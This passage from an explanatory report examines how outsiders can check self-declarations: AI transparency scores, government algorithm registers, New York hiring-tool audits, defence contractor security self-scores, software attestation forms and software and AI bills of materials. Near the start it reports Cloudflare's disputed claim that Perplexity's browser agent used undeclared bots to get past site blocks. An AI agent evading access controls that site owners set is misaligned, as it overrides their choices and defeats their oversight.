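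The index includes one case where the accuracy of a developer's declaration is disputed. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a browser agent, publishes the names its bots use when they visit websites, so that site owners can recognise them. Cloudflare, which protects websites, reported that Perplexity was also using undeclared bots with generic names to get around blocks. Perplexity disputed this. If Cloudflare was right, site owners who relied on the published names were blocking only some of Perplexity's bots. Cloudflare could investigate because the bots visited sites it protects. Outsiders have no comparable evidence for checking a developer's claims about its insider-threat programme.

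### Missing entries in public registers

Government bodies also leave many AI systems out of their algorithm registers. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations had told it about 433 AI systems, of which only about 5% appeared in the national Algorithm Register. The organisations had no legal duty to register the systems, so the omissions did not break the law.

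UK central departments must publish such records, but only 33 had been published by January 2025, and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the slow progress that year. Some departments had probably failed to comply, but the committee gave no count of the tools that departments should have recorded, so it is unclear how many. The Dutch auditors could calculate a share because they had first asked agencies what they used.

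Both figures measure missing entries. Finding outdated or wrong entries takes more work because someone has to compare each entry with the system in use, and few studies do this. A register could therefore become much more complete without anyone knowing whether its entries were accurate.

### New York's second look

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring tools, is a rare case where two checks of the same companies can be compared. The student investigators could not determine how many employers were breaking the law. In a December 2025 audit, the State Comptroller instead re-examined cases that the city had already reviewed.

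The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. If all 17 were real violations, the department had detected about 6% of them. Some may not have been, since the employers may not have used a tool covered by the law. But even if only half were real, the department missed most of them.

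The department also relied heavily on complaints, and it received two in two years. If an employer doesn't post the required notice, applicants may never learn that software ranked their applications, so employers that don't disclose are less likely to draw complaints.

In a client alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive and sophisticated enforcement from the department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, and points to increased funding and staffing. That forecast is about the department's work in general, and a larger staff would improve the detection rate for bias audits only if some of the staff worked on them.

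### A developer that tested its own system

Unlike the other researchers, Autischer and colleagues could examine the whole system, because they were self-certifying their own emotion-recognition model. Their results show how an accurate declaration can hide a serious fault.

The model classifies pictures of faces as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise. The original system's documentation focused on accuracy, and the rebuilt version chose the right emotion for 54% of the test pictures, a poor score but well above the 25% expected from random guessing. Further tests showed that the model's confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely more than if it had treated all four emotions as equally likely.

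The researchers also measured the model's entropy, or how evenly it spreads probability across the possible answers. If the model gives the four emotions probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₄, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ. It is zero when one answer has a probability of 1 and reaches its maximum, ln 4 or about 1.39, when all four are equally likely. The model scored 1.38, close to the maximum. A developer could have truthfully declared the 54% accuracy, and readers would not have known about this uncertainty.

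The researchers then built a larger network, added training pictures and labelled the faces by gender, race and age. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the 60% minimum for the assessment. Confidence rose to 79%, and entropy fell to 0.53. Part of the gain in confidence may have come from the new training method, which directly rewards a model for being confident when it is right.

The new labels also let the researchers compare groups. The improved model was right for nearly 70% of Caucasian faces and 62% of African-American faces, a gap of almost eight percentage points, which they judged acceptable. For people aged 70 and over, it was right only 46% of the time. The researchers left this unresolved because they couldn't find more pictures of older people, who were also not the main audience for the art installation that used the model. They noted that for other uses, the problem would need to be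 solved before certification.

These are defensible decisions for an art installation. But the people who built the model also decided which gaps were acceptable, and a company with a product to sell would have a financial reason to judge those gaps leniently. The researchers say an independent assessment would have provided additional validation. They also lacked time to assess other dimensions that carried a similar level of risk.

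Passing did not establish that the system complied with the EU's AI Act. The Act relies on harmonised standards, European technical standards that set out how to meet its requirements. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a system that meets the standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The full set of standards was unfinished when the researchers did their assessment, and the Fraunhofer catalogue they used is not one of them.

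A company selling such a system would also have to meet requirements that the exercise did not cover. It would need to check that the intended use was legal, since the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety purposes. It would also need a quality-management system, a plan for monitoring the product after sale, and a formal conformity assessment. A company could therefore truthfully declare that its system had passed an assessment for fairness and reliability, even if the system could not legally be sold for its intended use.

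### How many of the declarations were false?

The findings fall into the three categories as follows.

| Finding | Category | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: 11 of 16 companies at zero on weight security | Non-disclosure | How well the companies protect their weights |
| Wang and colleagues: eight of 16 companies at zero on rewards for reporting flaws | Non-disclosure, and probably non-compliance with the promise | Whether any company ran a programme that the researchers missed |
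| Wang and colleagues: Meta's and Salesforce's claims to have kept promises | Disputed declarations, not shown to be false | What the White House meant, and what Salesforce's bounty covered |
| Wan and colleagues: average of 41 out of 100 for transparency | Non-disclosure | Whether what the companies did disclose was accurate |
| Staufer and colleagues: no information for 135 of 240 safety entries | Non-disclosure | Which tests the developers ran in private |
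| Staufer and colleagues: Perplexity's published bot names | Possible false declaration | Whether the undeclared bots were Perplexity's |
| Dutch register: about 5% of reported AI systems listed | Non-disclosure | Whether the listed entries were accurate |
| UK standard (mandatory): 33 records by January 2025 | Non-disclosure, and probably some non-compliance | How many tools departments should have recorded |
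| Local Law 144 (mandatory): at least 17 potential cases among 32 companies | Probable non-compliance | How many of the companies used covered tools |
| Autischer and colleagues: accuracy figure that concealed low confidence | None of the three: a true but incomplete declaration | How common such faults are in commercial systems |

Most of the evidence is about non-disclosure, and none of it proves that a declaration was false. This doesn't show that AI developers' declarations are usually true, because these methods would miss most false declarations even if they were common. The White House commitments were often too vague for anyone to prove that a company had falsely claimed to keep them, and researchers with only public documents can seldom find out what a company did.

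The available figures therefore can't show how often AI developers' declarations are false. The 52% average, for instance, doesn't mean that companies broke 48% of their promises, because the missing points include promises kept in private, promises broken and documents the researchers didn't find. Licence tags on shared models and datasets are easier to check, because anyone can compare a tag with the licence on the original work. Researchers have found many incorrect tags this way.

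## What happened when US government suppliers scored their own security?

US defence suppliers offer a more direct test of self-attestation than AI developers do. Suppliers that hold sensitive government information must score their own computer security and report the result to the Defense Department, and outsiders later scored some of these companies on the same scale. Reporting is mandatory, unlike joining a voluntary AI registry, but for years the department did little to check the self-reported scores.

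### How the score works

The rules protect controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Since 2017, contractors that handle it have had to follow SP 800-171, a NIST standard with 110 security requirements. For example, staff must log in with more than a password, and contractors must disable accounts that nobody has used for a set period.

A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it doesn't meet, depending on how much harm the gap could do. The possible deductions total 313, so the lowest possible score is −203. Only a contractor that meets every requirement can truthfully report 110.

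The scale lets a company report gaps in its security honestly. A defence contractor can report a score of 60 and give a date by which it expects to reach 110, whereas the chatbot company in the earlier example could only tick "tested for safety" on the registry form or leave the box empty.

In 2020 the department set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether contractors met the requirements, and it simplified the programme in 2024. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the programme's three levels, each mandatory for the contracts it covers.

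| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about a federal contract | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor, every three years, or an accredited outside assessor if the information is defence-related |
| 3 | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

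Contractors at every level must also affirm each year that they still meet the requirements. The department planned to phase in the programme over three years from November 2025, starting with self-assessment.

### MORSECORP's 104

MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked for the Army and the Air Force. In January 2021 it reported a security score of 104. In July 2022 an outside cybersecurity consultant told the company that its score was actually −142.

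Failing a requirement deducts at most five points, so a score of −142 means that MORSECORP failed to meet at least 51 of the 110 requirements. The score of 104 it had reported would mean that it failed to meet at most six.

The company later accepted responsibility for the facts listed in the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. For more than four years, it used an outside firm to host its email without making sure the firm met the government's security standards. Until January 2021, when it reported its score, it had no consolidated written security plan for each of its systems. It did not implement all the required controls until at least February 2023, and some of the gaps could have let an attacker exploit the network or steal defence information.

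MORSECORP did not tell the department what the consultant had found, and it left the 104 in the department's database for 11 months after the warning. It corrected the entry in June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena.

A whistleblower sued MORSECORP under the False Claims Act, which makes a company liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for government money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can't avoid liability by choosing not to check. The Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. MORSECORP settled for $4.6 million, of which the whistleblower received $851,000, or about 18%.

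The admitted facts don't show whether anyone at MORSECORP lied in January 2021 or the company assessed itself badly. But from July 2022 it had a warning that its declared score was wrong by 246 points.

### LOGZONE's perfect score

LOGZONE, a logistics company in Huntsville, Alabama, reported a perfect security score of 110 while working on two Navy contracts. In 2024 the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, a team of government assessors, gave the company a negative score, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Summit 7's *A Perfect SPRS Score Turned Into a $507K Settlement*, a podcast by a firm that sells compliance services to defence contractors, puts that score at −170. If that is right, LOGZONE failed to meet at least 56 requirements after claiming to meet them all.

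The Justice Department announced the settlement on 18 June 2026. It alleged that LOGZONE had failed to implement required controls from May 2021 to March 2025, The Washington Times (2026) reported, and the company paid $507,144 to resolve the claims. *Not So Perfect* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, counts the case among a growing line of cybersecurity settlements under the Act.

Poor paperwork might explain part of the 280-point gap. Summit 7 says that the department has used "medium" assessments to check suspicious scores. In a medium assessment, government staff review the contractor's written security plan, whereas in a "high" assessment they verify the actual controls, on site or remotely. If LOGZONE had a medium assessment, it could have lost points for controls that existed but were poorly described in its plan. Even then, its claim of 110 would hardly have been justified,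 since the standard also requires an adequate plan.

### How typical are these cases?

Enforcement cases overrepresent badly inaccurate scores. The government has little reason to sue a contractor that reported 95 and deserved 90, and a whistleblower has little to gain from such a case. The government's own checks can also be selective. According to Summit 7, perfect scores attracted government assessors' attention. The MORSECORP and LOGZONE cases therefore show how far a declared score can be from the truth, but provide almost no evidence of how often this happens.

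The Defense Department Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) covered contractors that nobody had accused of fraud. Auditors picked 26 of 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, then dropped 17, mostly because the contracts had expired or the contractors didn't keep the relevant information on their own systems. All nine that remained had security deficiencies, such as weak passwords and unrepaired vulnerabilities. The audit predates the scoring system, so it can't show whether declared scores were accurate.

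The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) examined ten academic and research contractors, all of which had scored their own security. The auditors watched staff log in, read the results of network scans and compared lists of active accounts with lists of people who no longer needed access. Every contractor had at least one weakness. Five did not use automated controls to protect information on removable media such as USB sticks, four did not enforce strong enough logins, and four did not disable unused accounts.

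The Navy's reviewer disputed the most common finding, arguing that the NIST standard doesn't require technical controls on removable media if a contractor protects the information in other ways. But setting aside all five instances of that finding still leaves eight of the ten contractors with a weakness. The disagreement shows that two competent assessors can score the same contractor differently, even against a standard much more detailed than most AI pledges.

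A contractor with a security weakness may still have declared an accurate score. A contractor that reports 100 has already admitted to some gaps, and the auditors might have found those same gaps. The Inspector General redacted the scores and tested only selected controls, so readers can't compare the declared and actual totals. Three of the ten contractors had reported low scores, which suggests that some companies use the scale honestly. The auditors nevertheless concluded that relying on a self-assessment is "not an effective method" for determining compliance.

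The audit also shows that the department did little with the scores it had. It had not verified the controls at eight of the ten contractors, and the auditors found weaknesses at the other two as well. The Inspector General recommended more checks on older contracts. The department's head of contracting policy disagreed and said the department had obtained the reporting rule's intended benefits because all ten contractors had submitted scores, a standard that any score would meet, whether or not it was accurate.

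Some of the checks led to immediate fixes. One contractor's cloud administrator had accidentally allowed people to log back in with a single password for 72 hours, and corrected the setting during the audit. After the auditors' visit, another contractor began disabling unused accounts automatically. Some false declarations probably come from oversights like these, which companies would gladly fix if someone pointed them out.

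Both samples were small, and the auditors did not choose them to be statistically representative. The department has better data for an estimate, because its assessors rescore contractors that have already scored themselves. Comparing the two scores for every contractor assessed would be much more useful than a list of settlements. The comparison would still exaggerate the problem if assessors had picked the most suspicious scores, so the department would need to choose at least some contractors at random.

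Contractors' confidence can't replace such a comparison. Kovacs (2026), *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, covers two surveys that the security firms Kiteworks and CyberSheath published in August. As the title indicates, contractors became more confident about CMMC, but their ability to prove their compliance did not keep up.

### The suspension of outside assessment

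The second phase of CMMC would have replaced many of these self-assessments with outside ones from 10 November 2026. The outside assessors would have examined policies and technical records, interviewed employees and tested selected security measures, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the think tank CSIS. Many contractors would have had to pass before they could compete for contracts involving controlled unclassified information.

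On 13 July the Defense Department, which now also uses the name Department of War, suspended this phase and all later ones. In its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the department blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" that were driving innovative companies out of defence work. It kept the self-assessments and said that government assessors would continue to check selected contractors. A task force would review the whole programme within 60 days.

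In 2021, the department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. According to CSIS, the department's estimate for a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2 is about $102,000. Roughly $31,000 of that would go to the assessor, and the rest covers the company's own time and paperwork. A new supplier might have to spend this before winning its first contract. Some large contractors were also demanding Level 2 from small subcontractors that didn't yet need any controlled information, in case they needed it later.

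These burdens fall hardest on the small firms that make up about three-quarters of the defence industry. But the assessment is only a small part of the cost of compliance. The Small Business Administration, the federal agency for small firms, puts the total at up to about $594,000 per company, of which the assessor's $31,000 would be about 5%. Most of the total would go on measures the standard already required, such as new login systems, encryption and security staff.

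A company that had truthfully reported 110 would already have paid for most of this. If a company has to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on security because of an outside assessment, it had probably either reported a low score or declared controls it didn't have. Suspending the assessment saves companies the cost of the audit, but it also keeps false scores from being exposed. Meeting the standard still costs the same, so the suspension saves money on security only for companies that don't intend to meet it.

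Contractors' responses to the review fit this reading. *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by the security company Hive Systems, summarises reporting on 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some cited the price of outside assessments, but as one of several expenses.

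The shortage of assessors was a stronger practical reason for delay. By December 2025 the programme had 92 authorised assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors for an industry of about 200,000 companies. If just one company in ten needed an outside assessment every three years, each organisation would have to complete about 72 a year, and far more in any year when many companies applied at once.

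GAO found that the department had not assessed and documented what it would do if there were too few assessors, though GAO did not conclude that the shortage would make the programme fail. Officials told GAO that they could grant waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose of verifying security. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for such problems, and four months later it suspended the assessments.

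Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also raised objections unrelated to cost. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reported her argument that compliance doesn't equal security, because an assessment describes a company at only one point in time while attackers keep changing their methods. She also objected that the programme ignored the machinery that manufacturers use. Her point about time is correct, but it applies equally to self-assessments. For now the department has kept those and dropped most of the assessments that outsiders would have done.

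In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, opposed loosening the standard. The department itself seemed unsure what self-assessment achieves. In questions to industry that the SBA Office of Advocacy circulated, it asked, among other things, whether self-assessments had improved companies' security or whether companies did them "only for compliance purposes".

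The 60 days ended in September without a replacement. That month, Davies said the department had received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause. She acknowledged that officials still had to work out how to prove that contractors were following the rules. On 27 October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems, these included clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security frameworks and possibly a narrower restart of outside assessment. As of 30 October, the department had approved none of them.

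Contractors can still face lawsuits over false scores during the pause. The law firm McGuireWoods notes in *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) that liability under the False Claims Act doesn't depend on whether an outside assessor has examined the company. In *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (2026), Ramish and Prince see this risk growing. An outside assessment can warn an honest company that its score is wrong before a whistleblower reports it, while a company without one has to rely on its own judgement.

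The threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to be careful, but it works only if someone discovers that a score is false. In MORSECORP's case a whistleblower sued, and in LOGZONE's the government sent assessors. *Logged Out* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls LOGZONE's settlement the first of its kind to be publicly reported in the fiscal year, which was then more than eight months old. With so few public cases, a contractor that exaggerates its score could reasonably expect not to be caught.

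### The secure software form

The government also asked software companies for statements vouching for how they built their products. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, told agencies to obtain these statements from the producers of software they used. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released a common form in March 2024. The statements were mandatory for covered software, but not for open-source software that agencies obtained for free.

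The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed the form. The signatory affirmed that the company:

- built the software in secure environments, with measures such as strong logins, encryption and monitoring;
- made a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy;
- kept records of where its own code and outside components came from, as far as feasible;
- checked for vulnerabilities before release and afterwards, and had a way for outsiders to report them.

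The company also promised to tell agencies if any part of the statement stopped being true. A company that couldn't affirm everything could explain the gaps and submit a plan to close them, or provide an assessment by an approved outside assessor instead. Wilfully making a false statement on the form could be a crime.

The form was harder to check than the defence score. An auditor can establish whether a company encrypts its sensitive data, but the form's terms "good-faith effort" and "as far as feasible" are very open to interpretation. The form also produced no number, so an agency couldn't tell a company that barely met the requirements from one that far exceeded them.

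In January 2026 OMB withdrew the government-wide requirement in memorandum M-26-05. OMB described the old process as "unproven and burdensome" and said the process had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs, based on its own risk assessment.

Calling the form "unproven" is fair. Proving its value would have required evidence that companies changed their practices because of it, or that signatories' software had fewer serious flaws than comparable software, and a signed form is evidence of neither. In a January 2025 executive order, President Biden had complained that some suppliers promised to follow security practices but left well-known, exploitable vulnerabilities unfixed.

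That order also told CISA to check a sample of the forms against supporting evidence from the companies, and encouraged officials to refer any that failed this check to the Attorney General. President Trump removed these provisions in June 2025, seven months before OMB called the process unproven. The sample would have shown the government how often attestations were false, which neither the defence settlements nor the Inspector General's audits can show. The government later abandoned the form without finding this out.

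The charge that the form was burdensome is harder to judge because, like the argument over CMMC, it combines the cost of completing the form with the cost of following the security practices. A company that already follows the practices spends little on filling in and signing the form, apart from the lawyers' time. The practices can be expensive, but a buyer who wants secure software has to pay for them somehow. Letting each agency set its own terms could even add to the paperwork if a company that sells to ten agencies receives ten different requests.

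M-26-05 still allows agencies to use the form. It also allows them to require a software bill of materials from a producer, a list of the product's components that a buyer can compare with the software itself.

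## What can an outsider check with a software bill of materials?

Most software consists largely of code that somebody else wrote. Developers build their programs on libraries, which are packages of reusable code, and those libraries rely on other libraries. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of these components. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, a buyer with an accurate SBOM can quickly check whether a product contains that library.

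A software producer that signed the US government's secure development form made a few broad statements about its own conduct. In a software bill of materials (SBOM), the producer makes many narrow claims, each naming a library and a version. An outsider with access to the software can check many of these claims, but checking whether the list is complete is much harder.

### How a tool makes the list

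Developers rarely write an SBOM by hand. They run a generator, a program that searches for components in one or more of these places:

- the manifest, a file in which developers declare the libraries they want, often with a range of acceptable versions;
- the lockfile, which records the exact version of every library to install, including those that other libraries need;
- the source code, where import statements show which libraries the program uses;
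- the binaries, meaning the finished program, which may contain traces of known libraries.

The generator then writes an entry for each component, usually in a standard format, SPDX or CycloneDX. In 2021 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, set seven minimum fields for an SBOM. Four give each component's supplier, name, version and unique identifier. The other three record which components depend on which, who made the SBOM and when.

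CISA's *Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, a 2026 update written with partner agencies, lists 17 fields. The new ones include the component's licence, the name of the generator and a hash, which is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing one character changes the hash, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical.

The author can also sign the SBOM digitally. Signing software calculates a hash of the SBOM and processes it with the author's secret key. The recipient checks the result with the matching public key. A valid signature shows who signed the list and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the list is right, and CISA leaves checks of accuracy and completeness outside the scope of its minimum elements.

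Finally, the recipient's software looks up each component in a database of known vulnerabilities. Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, show how much the results depend on the version field. They looked up setuptools, a common Python library, in the public database OSV. The identifier "pkg:pypi/setuptools@77.0.3" returned two vulnerabilities. Without the version number, it returned six, because OSV listed every vulnerability recorded for any version. A buyer with the shorter identifier would have to work out which of the six applied to their version.

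### One missing component

Suppose the chatbot company from the earlier example also sells a version that customers install on their own servers. It contains three libraries, whose names are invented for this example.

| Component | Version | Needed by | In the SBOM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| chat-server | 3.2.0 | The chatbot | Yes |
| file-import | 1.8.4 | The chatbot | Yes |
| pdf-reader | 2.0.1 | file-import | No |

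A month after the sale, someone discovers that attackers can take over a server by sending pdf-reader a specially prepared document. The customer searches the SBOM, doesn't find pdf-reader and does nothing. Under CISA's guidance, an SBOM should be complete enough for a customer to conclude that the software doesn't contain an unlisted component. The incomplete list may therefore do more harm than no list, since a customer without one might have asked the company.

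| Check | Would it reveal the missing pdf-reader? |
|---|---|
| Confirm that the format is valid and every field is filled in | No, because both entries are complete |
| Verify the signature | No, because the company signed the short list |
| Compare the hashes of the listed components | No, because both match |
| Look up the listed components in a vulnerability database | No, because the lookup covers only listed components |
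| Look up what file-import needs in a public library collection | Yes, if file-import is public and declares that it needs pdf-reader |
| Generate a new SBOM from the source code | Perhaps, if the customer can get the code and the generator finds pdf-reader |
| Search the installed program for known libraries | Probably, unless someone has altered or disguised pdf-reader |

The first four checks take little effort and are easy to automate, but they can't be used to find anything missing from the list. The last two can, but they require access to the software. A customer who uses the chatbot through the company's website can't run them, because the program never leaves the company's servers. CISA adds that hosted software can change so often that supplying a new SBOM each time might overwhelm both the producer and the operator.

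### How much do generators miss?

An outsider can't reliably check an SBOM by generating a second one and comparing the two, because different generators usually produce quite different lists from the same software.

In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran six tools that generate software bills of materials on 3,287 public projects written mainly in C/C++, Java or Python. For each pair of tools, they divided the number of matching packages by the length of the longer list. Average agreement was 8% for C/C++, 13% for Java and 10% for Python.

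This measure is strict, since a generator that correctly lists 50 packages can't score above 50% against one that lists 100. ScanCode, one of the six generators, also matched the others on almost nothing, but leaving it out raises the averages only to between 10% and 16%. The best pair, Syft and cdxgen, agreed on 64% of packages in Java projects. When the researchers repeated the exercise a year later with newer versions, average agreement between generators had not improved, and the new versions matched their predecessors on only about half of the packages.

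To tell which of several conflicting lists is right, researchers need a ground truth, a reference list they have good reason to trust. Bhuiyan and colleagues built one for 600 popular projects, 200 each in Python, Java and JavaScript. For Python, they installed each project's dependencies and recorded what was installed. For Java, they used the standard build tool to work out every dependency. For JavaScript, they used lockfiles. They then measured what share of the components in the reference list each generator found.

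| Generator | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's built-in tool | 57.3% | 38.2% | 86.7% |
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 66.4% | 98.4% | 80.3% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 54.9% | 26.5% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 36.9% | 40.0% |

Even the best generator missed a third of the Python components. Longer lists weren't necessarily better. GitHub's tool generally listed more Python components than Microsoft's, but on average only 34% of its entries were in the ground truth, compared with 44% of Microsoft's.

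GitHub's tool also left out everything a component depended on if that component had no version number. If the chatbot company's manifest had named file-import without a version, the tool could have left pdf-reader out of the SBOM.

Wang, Wu and colleagues made a separate ground truth by hand. Two of them checked the dependency files and import statements of 100 Python projects and identified 660 packages. The best generator, again one of GitHub's, produced a usable SBOM for only 36 of the projects. In those, it found 58.5% of the packages, close to the 57.3% in the other study.

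### Why the lists differ

Some gaps in a software bill of materials come from choices about what to include. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) tested three generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects, using freshly generated lockfiles as the ground truth. On JavaScript, cdxgen found 99% of the packages, Syft 44% and Trivy 33%. On Rust, Syft found 100%, cdxgen 99% and Trivy 84%.

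The JavaScript scores were low mainly because Syft and Trivy leave out many development dependencies, such as testing tools that developers use but don't ship with the product. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages needed to run the software and none of the 4,930 used only in development. The list covered only 31% of the lockfile, but it is complete for a buyer who cares only about the finished product and very incomplete for one who worries that attackers might tamper with the developers' tools. Attackers have targeted such tools before, so Prado and colleagues want SBOMs to record each component's role so that recipients can filter the list themselves.

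Other gaps were errors in the tools. The tested version of cdxgen skipped every lockfile in a folder named "examples". It also misread source code comments, listing a component called "for" with the version number "license". Trivy removed some development packages but kept their dependencies.

The largest failures came when the researchers removed the lockfiles, and Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) found that when both tools were given lockfiles, their output fully matched them. The low JavaScript scores seem to conflict with this result, possibly because the two teams counted different kinds of package. A buyer should therefore ask which generator the company used, whether the project had a lockfile and whether the list covers development tools.

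The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes SBOMs mandatory for software products, with full compliance due by December 2027. Prado and colleagues warn that a company could unknowingly fail to comply just because of the SBOM generator it chose.

### Do published SBOMs meet the minimum?

GitHub generates SBOMs for the public projects it hosts. Bhuiyan and colleagues collected 10,000 of them, from 1,000 popular projects in each of ten programming languages. None contained all seven of NTIA's minimum elements, because they all lacked supplier information.

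The SBOMs are better than that result suggests, since they all included component names, identifiers, dependency relationships, authors and timestamps. A missing version number is a bigger problem than a missing supplier name because it can make a vulnerability search much less useful. In Swift projects, 98.8% of the SBOMs gave a version for every direct dependency, compared with 29.9% in Python projects.

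A filled-in supplier field doesn't help if the entry is wrong. In tests by Wang, Wu and colleagues, Microsoft's generator named a supplier for 62% of Python packages on average, far more than competing generators did, but its supplier accuracy was below 10% on the hand-checked projects. A buyer who checked only for empty fields would have preferred Microsoft's SBOMs without learning that most of the supplier names were unreliable.

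These figures describe SBOMs that generators made automatically for open-source projects. An SBOM that a company prepares for a paying customer may be better, because the company can correct the generator's output. None of these studies measured how often companies do this.

In its 2026 update, CISA replaced an earlier provision on tolerating mistakes with one on accommodating updates and corrections. It said that, after five years of technical progress, "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate". The tests support this for some combinations of generator and language, such as Microsoft's generator on Java or Syft on Rust, but not for Python or for a buyer who doesn't know how the company made the list.

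### Incomplete or dishonest?

In all of these tests, the researchers ran the generators or collected lists that GitHub had generated automatically, so suppliers had no chance to hide anything. The lists were still often badly incomplete, which makes a missing component weak evidence of dishonesty. The studies also can't show how often suppliers falsify their SBOMs, because they didn't test lists that suppliers had prepared.

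Whether an incomplete SBOM is a false declaration depends on what its author claims. CISA asks authors to state which information they don't know and which they are withholding, and an author who does this is honest about the gaps. If the chatbot company runs one generator and declares the list complete, its declaration is false, though probably made in good faith. If it deletes pdf-reader because of the vulnerability, it is deceiving its customers, but the file they receive may be the same in both cases.

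An auditor with access to the source code can test whether someone removed pdf-reader from the SBOM or the generator missed it. The SBOM should name the generator and its version, so the auditor can run the same version on the same files. If pdf-reader appears on the new list, someone may have removed it from the old one. If it doesn't, the generator is the more likely cause. The version must match because generators change a lot from year to year. Even then, the test isn't conclusive, because some generators look up information online and may get different results on different days.

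The pattern of omissions can help too. An outsider has more reason to question a company whose SBOM leaves out only libraries with serious known flaws than one whose SBOM leaves out components that its SBOM generator is known to miss.

*Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, describes research on attacks that exploit the way SBOM generators read project files. An outsider could use such an attack to manipulate an honest company's SBOM before the company signs it.

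Mismatched hashes need similar caution. Wang, Wu and colleagues found cases where two generators used the same algorithm but recorded different hashes for what appeared to be the same file. They blamed inconsistent file naming and poor instructions for reproducing the hashes. Often there are no hashes to compare, as Syft and Trivy recorded none in the tests by Prado and colleagues.

### What an AI bill of materials adds

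A list of software libraries leaves out much of what matters in an AI system. An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) also covers models, datasets and the steps developers took to make a model.

In 2023, CISA held that SBOMs should include AI models and the data they depend on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). CISA's 2026 minimum elements apply to AI software but add no fields for models or data. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) issued more specific, voluntary guidance in May 2026, with CISA among the publishers. Its seven groups of elements cover the SBOM itself, the whole system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. For each model, the elements include the producer, version, hash, licence, training, known limitations and any earlier model the developer made it from.

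Both main SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can describe AI models. SPDX has one set of fields, called a profile, for AI models and another for datasets. The AI profile covers training, performance metrics, limitations, energy use and the use of sensitive personal information. It also has a safety-risk rating, from low to serious, that the file's creator chooses. In CycloneDX, developers can describe a model's data, performance, intended uses and limitations in a structured model card attached to the model's entry.

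These formats make developers' statements easier to find and compare, but a developer can still enter false ones. The table shows what a recipient could confirm for the main fields.

| Field | What a recipient can confirm | What stays the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weight file | That the file received is the one listed | How the developer made the file |
| Library versions | Whether the installed software contains them | Which versions the developer used during training |
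| Model name and producer | Whether the file's hash matches one the producer has published | The model's identity, if the recipient can't obtain the file |
| Base model | That the named base model exists | That the developer built on it |
| Licence | Whether it matches the licence on the original work | Whether the developer had the right to use all the training data |
| Training datasets | That a named public dataset exists and matches its listed hash | That the developer trained on it, and on nothing else |
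| Data filtering | At most, that a described filter works on sample data | What the developer actually removed |
| Evaluation results | The score, if the recipient can rerun the same test on the same model | Which other results the developer left out |
| Known limitations | Whether the listed weaknesses appear in use | Whether the developer knows of others |
| Use of customer data | Whether the description agrees with the company's published policy | Whether the company follows the policy |

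The weight file's hash provides the firmest evidence. A customer who downloads the file can calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the AI-BOM. If they match, the customer has the exact file listed. A match does not show that the file is good, because the hashes would also match if someone had tampered with the model before the developer calculated the listed hash.

The customer also needs to know which file the hash covers. The G7 guidance gives the weights as an example but also allows a hash of "other model related artifacts". If the chatbot company hashed only a small settings file, it could replace the model's weights without changing the hash.

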